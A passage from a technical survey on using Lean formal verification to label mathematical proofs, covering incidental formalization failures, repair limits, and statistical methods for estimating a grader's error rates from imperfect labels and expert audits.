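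Labels for whole proofs can be quite unreliable even when labels for steps are good. LeanSide failed to verify 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But a single failure is enough to reject a proof, and the average submission had between eight and nine steps. If failures occurred independently, a 4% rate per step would lead to the rejection of more than a quarter of correct proofs.

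Unfaithful translation was rare for correct steps (18 of 1,038) but much more common for incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases, a student had made a slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. The translator silently fixed the slip to make the code compile, although it had been instructed to preserve mistakes. Many students noticed the change when they compared their step with the system's version, but nobody would make that comparison in an automatic labeling pipeline.

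Lean can also verify a faithful step for a reason the author did not have in mind. One student learned from the code comments that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. The label on such a step is right, but it doesn't show whether the student's intended reasoning was valid.

LeanSide's results suggest that testing a grader against its labels could make the grader look less accurate than it is. Suppose LeanSide rejected all 81 flawed or incomplete proofs and the grader made no mistakes. The grader would accept all 56 correct proofs, including the 15 that LeanSide rejected. By LeanSide's labels, it would have accepted 15 of the 96 proofs labeled invalid, a false acceptance rate of about 16%, when its real rate was zero.

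## What does it mean when a proof fails to formalize?

LeanSide rejected 15 of the 56 student proofs that experts considered fully correct. Such failures are incidental, meaning a sound informal proof fails to formalize for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. An invalid proof also fails if the translator follows it faithfully, and Lean can give the same error message in both cases.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, ran into this ambiguity when they translated the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* into Lean. In their system, Pistis, a language model searches for a Lean proof of each of Euclid's sentences. They list five possible explanations for a failed search: the model may not be good enough, the person checking the translated sentences may have made a mistake, the Lean version of Euclid's geometry may lack something, Euclid may have made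 a mistake, or his English translator may have made one. Only the last two are faults in the written proof.

### Causes of incidental failure

Sometimes Mathlib lacks a concept that the proof uses. Suppose a new paper defines a "lazy" graph and proves a theorem about it. Mathlib won't contain the definition, so the translator has to write it and prove its basic properties first. If the code refers to `IsLazy` without defining it, Lean reports an unknown identifier. Missing lemmas cause similar problems. Guo and colleagues gave LeanSide a library of small lemmas that covered the solutions they expected. LeanSide sometimes rejected valid steps from students who took an unusual route, because the library had no lemma for those steps.

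Syntax and version errors have even less to do with the mathematics. The function that adds 1 to a number is written `λ x, x + 1` in Lean 3 and `fun x => x + 1` in Lean 4, which rejects the old form because of its comma. *Sage* (2026), which describes a system for translating statements, reports that one early typo can set off dozens of error messages and that a model that receives all of them tends to rewrite correct code. Sage therefore passes on only the first five errors, with an instruction to concentrate on the first.

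A search can also run out of time. Suppose a proof counts the permutations of twelve objects that put every object back in its place when applied six times. A short argument about cycle lengths is enough, but a tactic that checked the permutations one by one would have to go through 479,001,600. Mao and colleagues tested how much the search method matters by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the translated sentences of 15 propositions, with and without Pistis's search procedure and tools. The model completed 6 of the 15 without them, in three attempts of up to 12 hours each, and all 15 with them, each within about three and a half hours. Treating the plain model's timeouts as errors would have meant marking nine proofs wrong that Lean accepted after a better search.

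A lemma's formal hypotheses may differ slightly from the facts at hand. If *a* is positive and *ab* = *ac*, any reader will cancel *a*. Mathlib's cancellation lemma asks for a proof that *a* ≠ 0, and a proof that 0 < *a* is a different object:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (h : a * b = a * c) : b = c :=
  mul_left_cancel₀ ha.ne' h
```

The suffix `.ne'` converts one fact into the other. Without it, Lean rejects the proof.

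Finally, a formalization may fail at a step that readers find obvious but that Lean requires to be proved. Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by supposing that the sides *AB* and *AC* are unequal. One must then be greater, and he writes, "Let AB be greater." Readers can see that the other case is the same with the letters exchanged, but Lean requires a proof of this. Mao and colleagues supply one with the tactic `wlog`, short for "without loss of generality". They note that such steps often hide errors, because the symmetry is not always real. It is therefore reasonable to require a proof, but a failure here may only mean that the translator has not yet proved the symmetry.

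Unstated conventions cause similar failures. Students using LeanSide wrote *P* = *U*Σ*V* without saying that the letters stood for matrices, and the system could interpret them as real numbers.

Lean's messages do not reliably show which of these causes applies. Experts found that only 61 of 97 LeanSide messages about single steps reflected what was wrong with the step. Many concerned details much finer than anything the student had written. In about one in eight rounds of revision, students resubmitted the same proof or added detail to help the system process it.

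### Three outcomes instead of two

If a pipeline has only two outcomes, every incidental failure produces the label "incorrect". A third outcome avoids this:

- **Proved:** Lean accepts a proof of a faithful translation of the claim.
- **Refuted:** Lean accepts a proof that a faithful translation of the claim is false.
- **Unresolved:** Lean has accepted neither, or the translation is doubtful.

FaithSieve, the grader by Wang and colleagues, already sorts its checks of individual steps this way. *SeQLean* (2026), which uses Lean to decide whether two database queries always give the same result, also records why a case is unresolved. It distinguishes attempts that ran out of time from those in which the tactic tried everything it could and stopped. More time may help in the first case, but the second needs a stronger tactic. SeQLean reports that two queries differ only when it has a concrete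 database on which they give different results and a Lean proof of the difference, never because a proof failed.

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to refute a step. Suppose a proof goes from 2*x* = 14 to *x* = 8. The assumption rules out the conclusion, so Lean can prove that the conclusion is false. Now suppose a proof goes from *x*² = 4 to *x* = 2. The conclusion could be true, but it doesn't follow, because *x* = −2 satisfies the assumption too. Lean can confirm the counterexample:

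```lean
import Mathlib

example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = 4 → x = 2 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h (-2) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h2
```

A whole proof is labeled "correct" only if Lean proves every step and the steps together give the theorem. It is labeled "incorrect" if Lean refutes a step that the argument relies on. All other proofs are unresolved and get no label, which lowers coverage. The refuted step may not contain the first mistake, because an unresolved step before it could also be wrong. FaithSieve therefore reexamines the unresolved steps before a refuted one to find the first error.

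### The limits of refutation

Lean can refute a false theorem, but it can't refute a true theorem whose proof is invalid. Checking the proof's individual steps can still expose the error if one of them is false. The student who used *r* for both even numbers in effect claimed that any two even numbers are equal, and 2 and 4 are a counterexample. Mao and colleagues similarly refuted a model-written proof about isosceles triangles that included the false claim that one of the angles was a right angle.

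Many invalid proofs contain only true statements. The student's proof of the extreme value theorem went straight from "*M* is the least upper bound of *f*" to "*f* equals *M* somewhere". This step has no counterexample because it is true under the theorem's assumptions, but justifying it takes most of the theorem's proof, which the student left out. Mathlib already contains the theorem, so Lean can prove the step in one line, and the outcome would then be "proved" for a step that a careful grader should reject.

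Some gaps can be refuted if one tests only the reasons the writer gives. The student's stated reason, that *M* is the least upper bound, is not enough on its own, as the earlier counterexample *f*(*x*) = *x* shows. But someone has to decide which unstated facts the student was entitled to use. If the student was relying on compactness without saying so, the counterexample does not apply. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective rule for how large an omission must be to count as a gap. They marked 52 gaps in Euclid's text, including two references to the wrong proposition. In one, the proof halves a line but cites the proposition about halving an angle. The statement is true, so refutation could not have found the mistake.

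LeanSide estimates the size of a gap by counting lemmas. Guo and colleagues matched some of the lemmas in its library to items in the marking scheme. If the prover needs more than one of these to verify a step, LeanSide warns the student that the step may be too large. If the prover needs more than two to get from the student's steps to the theorem, LeanSide treats the proof as incomplete, even though Lean has accepted everything. This works for exercises with a marking scheme, but research papers don't have one.

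If a study counts only refuted proofs as invalid, it can greatly underestimate a grader's false acceptance rate. Suppose 15 of 40 invalid proofs contain a false step that Lean refutes, while the other 25 have only gaps and stay unresolved. If a grader accepts 1 of the 15 and 10 of the 25, its false acceptance rate is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, but its rate on the refuted proofs alone is 1 out of 15, or about 7%.

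### When to trust Lean's choice of an answer

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji et al., 2026) studies when to trust a Lean proof if most attempts to produce one fail. Its system selects among final answers and does not grade proofs, and the study excluded problems that ask only for a proof. But it faces the same difficulty, since a missing Lean proof may or may not mean that an answer is wrong.

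For each of 378 problems from MATH-500, a small model writes 32 solutions. The system groups equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and weights each group by its share of the solutions. For up to four of the most common answers, a second model translates the claim that the answer is right into a Lean statement, with one round of repair. The system then tries to prove each statement using a fixed set of tactics, with 20 seconds for each attempt.

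Lean proved 140 of the 1,403 answer groups. Another 271 had a well-formed Lean statement that the tactics could not prove. No search ran out of time. The remaining 992 had no well-formed statement, so most failures came before any proof search and provide very little evidence about whether the answer was right.

Bourigault and colleagues define proved coverage as the combined weight of the answers that Lean proved. The most common proved answer was correct in 96% of the 85 problems with coverage of at least 75%, but only 20% of the time when coverage was below 25%. They call this drop a coverage cliff. The 20% is imprecise because Lean proved any answer in only about ten of the low-coverage problems, but the difference is too large to be chance.

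One reason for the sharp drop is that the statement proved in Lean may not match the original problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one translation was the statement that some number greater than 125 equals 129. Bourigault and colleagues estimate that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful, based on one person's audit of 45 examples.

Their rule for abstaining uses proved coverage (defined above), typed coverage, and the margin. Typed coverage is the combined weight of the answers with a well-formed Lean statement, whether or not Lean proved it. The margin is the weight of the most common proved answer minus the weight of the most common unproved one. If 20 of 32 solutions give 1/2, 8 give 3/4, and Lean proves only 3/4, the margin is 8/32 − 20/32 = −0.375. Here the proof supports an answer that most of the solutions contradict.

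The system returns the proved answer only if all three quantities reach their thresholds and Lean has not proved two different answers. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers choose the thresholds on problems with known answers, aiming for 95% confidence that at most 15% of the returned answers are wrong. If no thresholds meet this target, the system abstains on every problem.

With the original translator, the stricter of two methods for choosing thresholds made the system abstain on every problem in all 20 random splits of the data. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialized in Lean, raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28% to 79%. The stricter method then worked in 17 of the 20 splits, and the system answered about 48% of problems with 98% accuracy. But Lean was hardly needed to reach this accuracy. Without it, the most common answer was right 91% of the time, and a rule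 that abstained when the model's confidence was low answered 89% of problems with 97% accuracy.

A comparison of two translators is more informative for labeling proofs. With the same answers and tactics, the 8B translator led to 493 proved answer groups, while its larger 32B version led to only 347. Both produced about as many well-formed statements, so the difference came from how they wrote the statements. A pipeline that treated "unproved" as "wrong" would have labeled many answers differently depending on the translator.

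### Separating faulty mathematics from faulty code

A model that Leang and colleagues call the error judge sorts Magenta's failures into mathematical errors and code errors. It reads the problem, the informal solution, the Lean statement, the failed proof and Lean's message. Code errors include missing lemmas, timeouts and unfinished proofs, as long as someone could fix them without changing the mathematics. Leang and colleagues instruct the judge to classify a failure as a code error when the evidence is ambiguous.

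In the π⁷ example, the problem is to count the permutations of six elements that return every element to its place when applied six times. The informal solution, based on a misreading of six as seven, gave the answer 1. The translator worked from the problem and wrote that there is exactly one such permutation for six applications, which is false. The prover followed the solution and wrote a proof for seven applications, where the claim is true. Magenta doesn't accept a proof that changes the statement, so the attempt failed, and the judge correctly attributed the failure to the mathematics.

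Leang and colleagues do not report how often the judge is right, but they give the causes of 14 failures that it attributed to the mathematics in solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American competition. Twelve were mistakes such as misread numbers, faulty arithmetic and unsupported steps. The judge attributed the other two to the mathematics after repeated repairs to the code had failed, which is weak evidence of a mathematical mistake. The list also can't show how many mathematical errors the judge attributed to the code. In LeanPRM, a model making a similar decision seems to have classified many sound steps as mathematical errors, which is another reason for caution.

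The kind of error message is a poor substitute for the judge because the mix of errors depends heavily on which system writes the code. When Magenta used the prover Leanstral, 64% of failed rounds ended with an unfinished proof or a failed tactic, and 27% broke a rule, for example by using `sorry`. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the prover, the most common failure was a type mismatch, at 46%.

Magenta eventually proved an answer to all 30 AIME problems, so its judge was good enough for a solver that can try again. On the harder problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved all six when it used Lean's messages, but only one when it instead made 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem. This comparison shows that Lean's feedback helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's decisions. A judge in a labeling pipeline needs to be more accurate than one in a solver, because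 a wrong decision can become a permanent label.

### How much repair to allow

More repair attempts reduce incidental failures, but they also give the translator more chances to fix a faulty argument. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of formalizing a valid proof and a 5% chance of silently repairing an invalid one.

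| Attempts allowed | Valid proofs that still fail | Invalid proofs silently repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

Late successes deserve the most suspicion. If 60 of 100 proofs are valid, the first attempt formalizes about 30 valid proofs and 2 invalid ones. The sixth formalizes about 0.9 valid proofs and 1.5 invalid ones, because few valid proofs are left. Real attempts are not independent and the probabilities vary from proof to proof, but valid proofs that are easy to formalize will still be formalized first.

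Existing systems set very different limits on repairs and proof attempts. Bourigault and colleagues allow one round of repair, and *MathlibLemma* (2026), which generates small lemmas missing from the library, allows two. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) sets a fixed limit for each failed tactic. Magenta allows up to 4,096 proof attempts per statement, which suits a solver that needs only one correct proof. None of these limits was chosen to keep silent repairs rare. A labeling pipeline could start with two or three attempts and test that limit on valid proofs and on copies of them with planted mistakes. The limit is too high if the later attempts formalize few additional valid proofs but repair many of the planted mistakes.

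What the translator may change also matters. LeanSide made its 12 silent corrections while revising the statement of a student's step to make it compile, and its prover then worked on a fixed claim. Pistis also uses a script to check that the proof search has not altered the translated sentences. Repairs to the wording of a step should therefore be few, and someone should compare each one with the original. Repairs to the proof of a fixed step are safer because they cannot turn a false claim into a true one. But a long search may fill a gap that the writer left, so the time allowed should reflect how much a reader would be expected to supply.

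Instructions alone do not prevent such substitutions. Leang and colleagues told Magenta's prover to follow the informal solution and not to check every case by computer unless the solution did so. The corrected solution to the permutation problem counts eight types of permutation and adds them up:

> 120 + 40 + 120 + 40 + 15 + 45 + 15 + 1 = 396

The published Lean proof instead has the computer check all 720 permutations, which confirms the answer but not the counting argument. If two of the eight counts had been wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, the same Lean proof would still have worked.

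When the attempts run out, the pipeline should try to prove the negation of the failed step, if it has not already. If that also fails, the pipeline should mark the proof unresolved. It should do the same if the translation is doubtful, a needed definition is missing, or the only evidence of a mistake is a model's opinion. In these cases, leaving a `sorry` in the code is better than changing the claim until Lean accepts it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) adopts this rule for a large translation project, where a faithful statement with a `sorry` counts as progress and a proved but unfaithful one has to be undone.

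## How is a grader's error rate calculated from imperfect labels?

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an established reference test that also makes mistakes. The comparison measures how often the two tests agree, not how often the new one is right, so Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls the resulting figures "apparent". In one trial, a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory test. If the laboratory test found only 90% of all infections and gave no false alarms, the rapid test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%, because it also missed most of the infections that the laboratory test did not find.

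When a study compares a grader with formal labels, the grader corresponds to the new test and the labels to the reference.

### Correcting the apparent rates

Suppose a collection contains 600 valid and 400 invalid proofs. A translator formalizes 70% of the valid proofs and 10% of the invalid ones, whose errors it silently repairs. Proofs that the translator formalizes get the label "correct", and the rest get the label "incorrect". The grader accepts 95% of the valid proofs and 30% of the invalid ones.

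| | Labeled "correct" | Labeled "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 420 | 180 |
| Invalid proofs | 40 | 360 |
| All proofs | 460 | 540 |
| Accepted by the grader | 399 + 12 = 411 | 171 + 108 = 279 |
| Apparent acceptance rate | 89.3% | 51.7% |

The grader accepts more than half of the proofs labeled invalid, but its actual false acceptance rate is 30%. Of the 279 accepted proofs labeled invalid, 171 are valid proofs that the translator failed to formalize.

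Let *V* be the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts and *F* the share of invalid ones, which is the false acceptance rate. Let *A*₁ and *A*₀ be the apparent acceptance rates for proofs labeled "correct" and "incorrect". Finally, let *a* be the share of "correct" labels that are wrong, here 40/460, and *b* the share of "incorrect" labels that are wrong, here 180/540. Each apparent rate is a mixture of the two true ones:

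> *A*₁ = (1 − *a*)*V* + *aF*
>
> *A*₀ = *bV* + (1 − *b*)*F*

Solving these equations for the true rates gives

> *V* = ((1 − *b*)*A*₁ − *aA*₀) / (1 − *a* − *b*)
>
> *F* = ((1 − *a*)*A*₀ − *bA*₁) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In the example, the denominator is 1 − 0.087 − 0.333 = 0.580. The numerator is 0.551 for *V* and 0.174 for *F*, so *V* is 95% and *F* is 30%, as they should be. The false rejection rate is 1 − *V*, or 5%.

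A better translator makes the correction less important. If it formalized 95% of the valid proofs and only 1% of the invalid ones, the apparent rates would be 94.5% and 34.6%, already close to the true rates.

### Where the error shares come from

Experts estimate *a* and *b*, which can't be calculated from the comparison alone, by reading a random sample of the proofs with each label and deciding which are valid. In the example, they should find that about 9% of the "correct" labels and a third of the "incorrect" ones are wrong.

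The medical literature usually starts instead from the reference test's sensitivity and specificity. Here the sensitivity is the share of valid proofs that the translator formalizes (70%), and the specificity is the share of invalid proofs that it does not formalize (90%). *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows the equivalence of two classic corrections that use these numbers, one published in 1966 and the other in 1981. Both corrections give the same answer as the formulas above. To measure sensitivity and specificity, one can run the translator on proofs that experts have already judged.

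The shares *a* and *b* measured on one mix of valid and invalid proofs cannot be reused for a different mix. With 200 valid and 800 invalid proofs, the same translator would produce 140 right and 80 wrong "correct" labels, so *a* would rise from 9% to 36% and *b* would fall from 33% to 8%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix changes, provided that the translator's errors depend only on whether a proof is valid. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a similar assumption, a correction can remain accurate when the mix changes.

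Later studies found cases where that assumption fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of judges that assess records of AI agents carrying out tasks. One judge recognized 84% of the successes among the shortest records but only 18% among the longest. The accuracy of formal labels probably also varies with length, since a longer proof gives the translator more steps at which to fail. A study that compares graders on exam scripts and research papers therefore needs a separate audit for each type of document.

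### When the grader and the labels share mistakes

The correction also assumes conditional independence, meaning that the grader accepts wrongly labeled proofs as often as correctly labeled proofs of the same kind. That is, it accepts invalid proofs that were repaired during formalization as often as other invalid proofs, and valid proofs that failed to formalize as often as those that did formalize.

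Now suppose the grader tends to overlook the same flaws that the translator repairs. It accepts 32 of the 40 repaired proofs and 88 of the other 360 invalid ones. Its true false acceptance rate is still 30% (120 of 400), and its results for valid proofs are unchanged. But it now accepts 431 of the 460 proofs labeled "correct" and 259 of the 540 labeled "incorrect", so *A*₁ is 93.7% and *A*₀ is 48.0%. With the same *a* and *b*, the formulas give a false acceptance rate of 21.7% and an acceptance rate for valid proofs of 100.6%.

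The second figure is impossible, so the researcher can at least tell that something is wrong. With weaker sharing, the problem might go unnoticed. If the grader accepted 20 of the repaired proofs and 100 of the others, the correction would give 26.7% and 97.2%, which look plausible but make the grader seem more accurate than it is.

When Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalyzed data on two devices for detecting tooth decay, the standard correction gave impossible sensitivities of 104% and 109%. They caution that such values can arise by chance, especially when the condition is very rare or very common, so they don't prove that the two tests share errors.

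According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, errors in the reference usually make a test look worse than it is if they are independent of the test's own errors, but make it look better if the two strongly share errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the second effect with a hypothetical reference test that detects only half of all cases. If a new test's results have a correlation of 0.4 with the reference's among people who have the disease, its true sensitivity of 80% appears to be 96%.

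### Why models make the same mistakes

The labels and the grader are especially likely to share errors when one family of models translates, labels and grades. A model that supplies a missing reason while translating a proof may also supply it while grading, and so fail to notice that the writer left it out. An audit by a related model may also miss the problem. In LeanPRM, for example, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Claude models to write the proofs, sort the failures and audit the labels.

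Choosing a grader from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, even after controlling for company, between more accurate models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) lists likely causes, including shared training texts, shared benchmarks, and training one model on another's output.

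Adding more model judges helps less than adding independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The translator and the grader can also make errors on the same proofs because of features of the proofs themselves, even if the two systems are unrelated. A translator can easily repair a small slip in an otherwise clear argument, and a grader can easily miss it. A valid proof that skips many steps is hard to formalize, and a strict grader may reject it for skipping them.

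Without assuming anything about shared errors, one can calculate the range of error rates that fit the data. Obradović derives such bounds for a reference test whose sensitivity and specificity are known. The bounds apply to the example with 32 accepted repairs as follows.

- Of the 460 proofs labeled "correct", 40 are invalid. The grader rejected only 29 proofs in this group, so it must have accepted at least 11 invalid ones, and it may have accepted all 40.
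- Of the 540 labeled "incorrect", 360 are invalid. The grader rejected 281 in this group, so it accepted at least 79 invalid ones. It accepted 259 proofs in all, and every one of them could be invalid.

The grader therefore accepted between 90 and 299 invalid proofs, a false acceptance rate of 22.5% to 74.8%. This range includes the true 30% but not the "corrected" 21.7%. Obradović also considers assuming that the other test is wrong at least half the time when the reference is wrong. For the repaired proofs, this assumption raises the lower bound only to 24.8%. The labels and their overall error rates are not enough for a useful estimate, so the audit has to supply more information.

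### Auditing by label and verdict

The solution is to record the grader's verdict on each proof the experts check. The experts then sample from four groups instead of two. The table shows these groups for the example with shared errors. The values in its last two columns can come only from the experts' reading.

| Formal label | Grader's verdict | Proofs | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | Accept | 431 | 399 | 32 |
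| "correct" | Reject | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| "incorrect" | Accept | 259 | 171 | 88 |
| "incorrect" | Reject | 281 | 9 | 272 |

The experts estimate the share of invalid proofs in each group from a sample, and the researcher multiplies that share by the size of the group. For example, if 7.4% of the sampled proofs in the first group are invalid, the whole group contains about 32 invalid proofs. Across all the groups, the grader accepted 32 + 88 = 120 of the 32 + 8 + 88 + 272 = 400 invalid proofs, which gives the true error rate of 30%.

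This method does not require conditional independence, because it measures how often the grader and the labels are wrong together. More elaborate versions use a model to predict each proof's validity and correct the predictions with the audited sample. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the validity of such methods depends on how researchers draw the sample, not on assumptions about how models err. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, reusing one pair of error rates for four agents biased an estimated success rate by as much as 24.5 percentage points. Random human audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

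Experts must sample all four groups, including those in which the label and the grader agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss errors that the two share. If experts corrected all 288 disputed labels in the example and left the rest unchanged, the 32 repaired proofs that the grader accepted would still count as valid. The calculated false acceptance rate would be 88 out of 377, or 23%. Medical statisticians call this kind of distortion verification bias.

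A model auditor that misses the same errors would distort the estimate in a similar way. If it approved those 32 proofs, the estimate would be 88 out of 368, or 24%, even with a perfect sampling plan. Auditors should therefore be people who can judge the mathematics, and they should not see the formal label or the grader's verdict. Their mistakes also affect the estimate, so two people should independently read at least some of the proofs.

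### How many proofs to audit

Error rates estimated from small audits are very uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues tested their two-judge rule against human reviewers, 3 of its 13 rejections were wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 8% to 50%. They used the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula when counts are small.

Suppose experts check 100 of the "incorrect" labels in the first version of the worked example, where errors are independent, and find 33 wrong. The Wilson interval for *b* is 25% to 43%. With the other quantities fixed, the corrected false acceptance rate could then be from 19% to 38%. In a large collection, estimating *b* to within 5 points would take about 340 checks, and halving that margin would take four times as many.

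Labeling more proofs by machine does little to reduce this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues show why for a related quantity, the share of all proofs that are valid, θ. Let *p* be the share labeled "correct" among *n* proofs, *q*₁ the translator's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. Researchers measure *q*₁ on *m*₁ proofs known to be valid and *q*₀ on *m*₀ known to be invalid. Then

> θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

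and the variance of this estimate is approximately

> [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)²

In the example, θ is (0.46 + 0.9 − 1)/0.6 = 60%. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are both 100, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points with 1,000 labeled proofs and still about 10 with a million, because only the first term shrinks as *n* grows. An interval based on *n* alone therefore makes the result look much more certain than it is.

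The translator's quality strongly affects the margin of error through the denominator. If the translator formalized 50% of the valid proofs and repaired 30% of the invalid ones, the denominator would be 0.2² instead of 0.6², and the same effort would give a margin of about 38 points. Fiedler advises reporting *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 with a confidence interval for each model under evaluation, and treating every estimate with caution when that value is low.

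Formal labels can still save experts some work. In the example with shared errors, experts who check a simple random sample of 200 proofs can estimate the false acceptance rate to within about 9 points. If they instead check all 29 proofs in the smallest of the four groups and 57 in each of the others, they still check 200 proofs but can estimate the rate to within about 7 points. However, only about two of the 57 proofs with an "incorrect" label and a "reject" verdict would be valid, so the estimate of the false rejection rate would be based on very few cases.

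The savings in expert labels are not guaranteed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) compared two ways to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The first checks a random sample of the model's answers by hand. The second corrects a model judge's verdicts using error rates measured by hand. The second method needed fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model on one benchmark, and in none on the other. By the paper's formula, using a translator with the error rates in the worked example to estimate the share of valid proofs would take about 1.8 times as many expert labels as checking a random sample. Formal labels are more useful for dividing proofs into groups to audit than as verdicts to correct afterwards.

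The error in the estimate also depends on how many answers experts label from each group. When Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, a few groups held most of the answers. With 200 labels, taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 when the numbers were proportional to group size. In theory, the best allocation takes more answers from groups that are large and contain a balanced mix of valid and invalid proofs. Since nobody knows the mix in advance, Ameur and colleagues recommend a random pilot audit, followed by a second round that uses its results. In their simulations, a uniform audit had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation.

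Researchers should also fix the size of the audit before they start, because ordinary intervals are not valid if researchers check them every few proofs and stop once the result seems clear. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, checking the intervals after every observation. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

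Proofs of the same theorem share one formal statement, so their labels are not independent, and reading all the proofs may reveal little more about the translator than reading one. An audit should therefore sample theorems at random, then proofs, and calculate its intervals from the variation between theorems. Ameur and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring such groups by simulating eight equally capable systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, and analyzing the results by project reduced this to 3.5%.

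## How does the bias towards formalizable mathematics change the result?

A formal test can measure a grader only on the proofs that Lean confirms or refutes. This creates selection bias, because the unresolved proofs tend to differ from the resolved ones in field, length, style and difficulty, and the grader may do better or worse on them.

Longer proofs are less likely to be translated successfully, because each step gives the translator another chance to fail. If each step failed independently at LeanSide's rate of about 4%, a sound 8-step proof would pass completely 72% of the time, but a sound 50-step proof only 13% of the time. The style of an argument matters too. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of textbook exercises about the regular 17-sided polygon, in which the first two are pure algebra but the later ones ask for a straightedge-and-compass construction,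 which would take considerable effort to define properly in Lean. The choice of source can also narrow a collection before translation starts. About 98% of LeanPRM's proofs concern theorems from two competition-style collections, so a grader's score on LeanPRM is no evidence of how well the grader judges topology.

The bias towards formalizable mathematics can skew the measured accuracy of graders, since Gonzalez and colleagues found that accuracy differs greatly between fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's marks in combinatorics were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 lower than the experts, perhaps because the models deducted marks for omitted routine steps and the experts did not. These models are old, and the differences may be smaller for newer ones.

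### An example with two fields

Suppose a collection contains 200 invalid proofs in each of two fields. Lean settles 80% of them in field A and 20% in field B. The grader wrongly accepts 10% of the invalid proofs in field A and 40% in field B, whether or not Lean settles them. Assume every formal label is right, so that selection is the only problem.

| | Field A | Field B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
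| Invalid proofs | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Invalid proofs that Lean settles | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Settled invalid proofs that the grader accepts | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| All invalid proofs that the grader accepts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is 16% (32 out of 200) among the settled proofs, but 25% (100 out of 400) over the whole collection. The test underestimates the rate because field A, where the grader does well, supplies half of the invalid proofs but four fifths of the settled ones.

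Reweighting corrects this by giving each field its proper share. Let *F*ᴬ and *F*ᴮ be the false acceptance rates among the settled proofs of each field, and *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ the fields' shares of all invalid proofs. Then

> *F* = *w*ᴬ*F*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ*F*ᴮ = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

The weights are hard to find because they are each field's share of the *invalid* proofs, and nobody knows in advance how many unresolved proofs are invalid. Counting Lean's "incorrect" labels does not help, because Lean can refute only proofs that contain a false step. If a researcher wrongly assumed that three quarters of the invalid proofs were in field B, the result would be 32.5%. Experts can estimate the weights by reading a random sample of proofs from each field.

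A more cautious researcher can assume nothing about how the grader judged the 200 invalid proofs that Lean left unresolved. The grader then accepted between 8% of the 400 invalid proofs (32, if it rejected all the unresolved ones) and 58% (232, if it accepted them all). This range is 50 percentage points wide because Lean left 50% of the invalid proofs unresolved.

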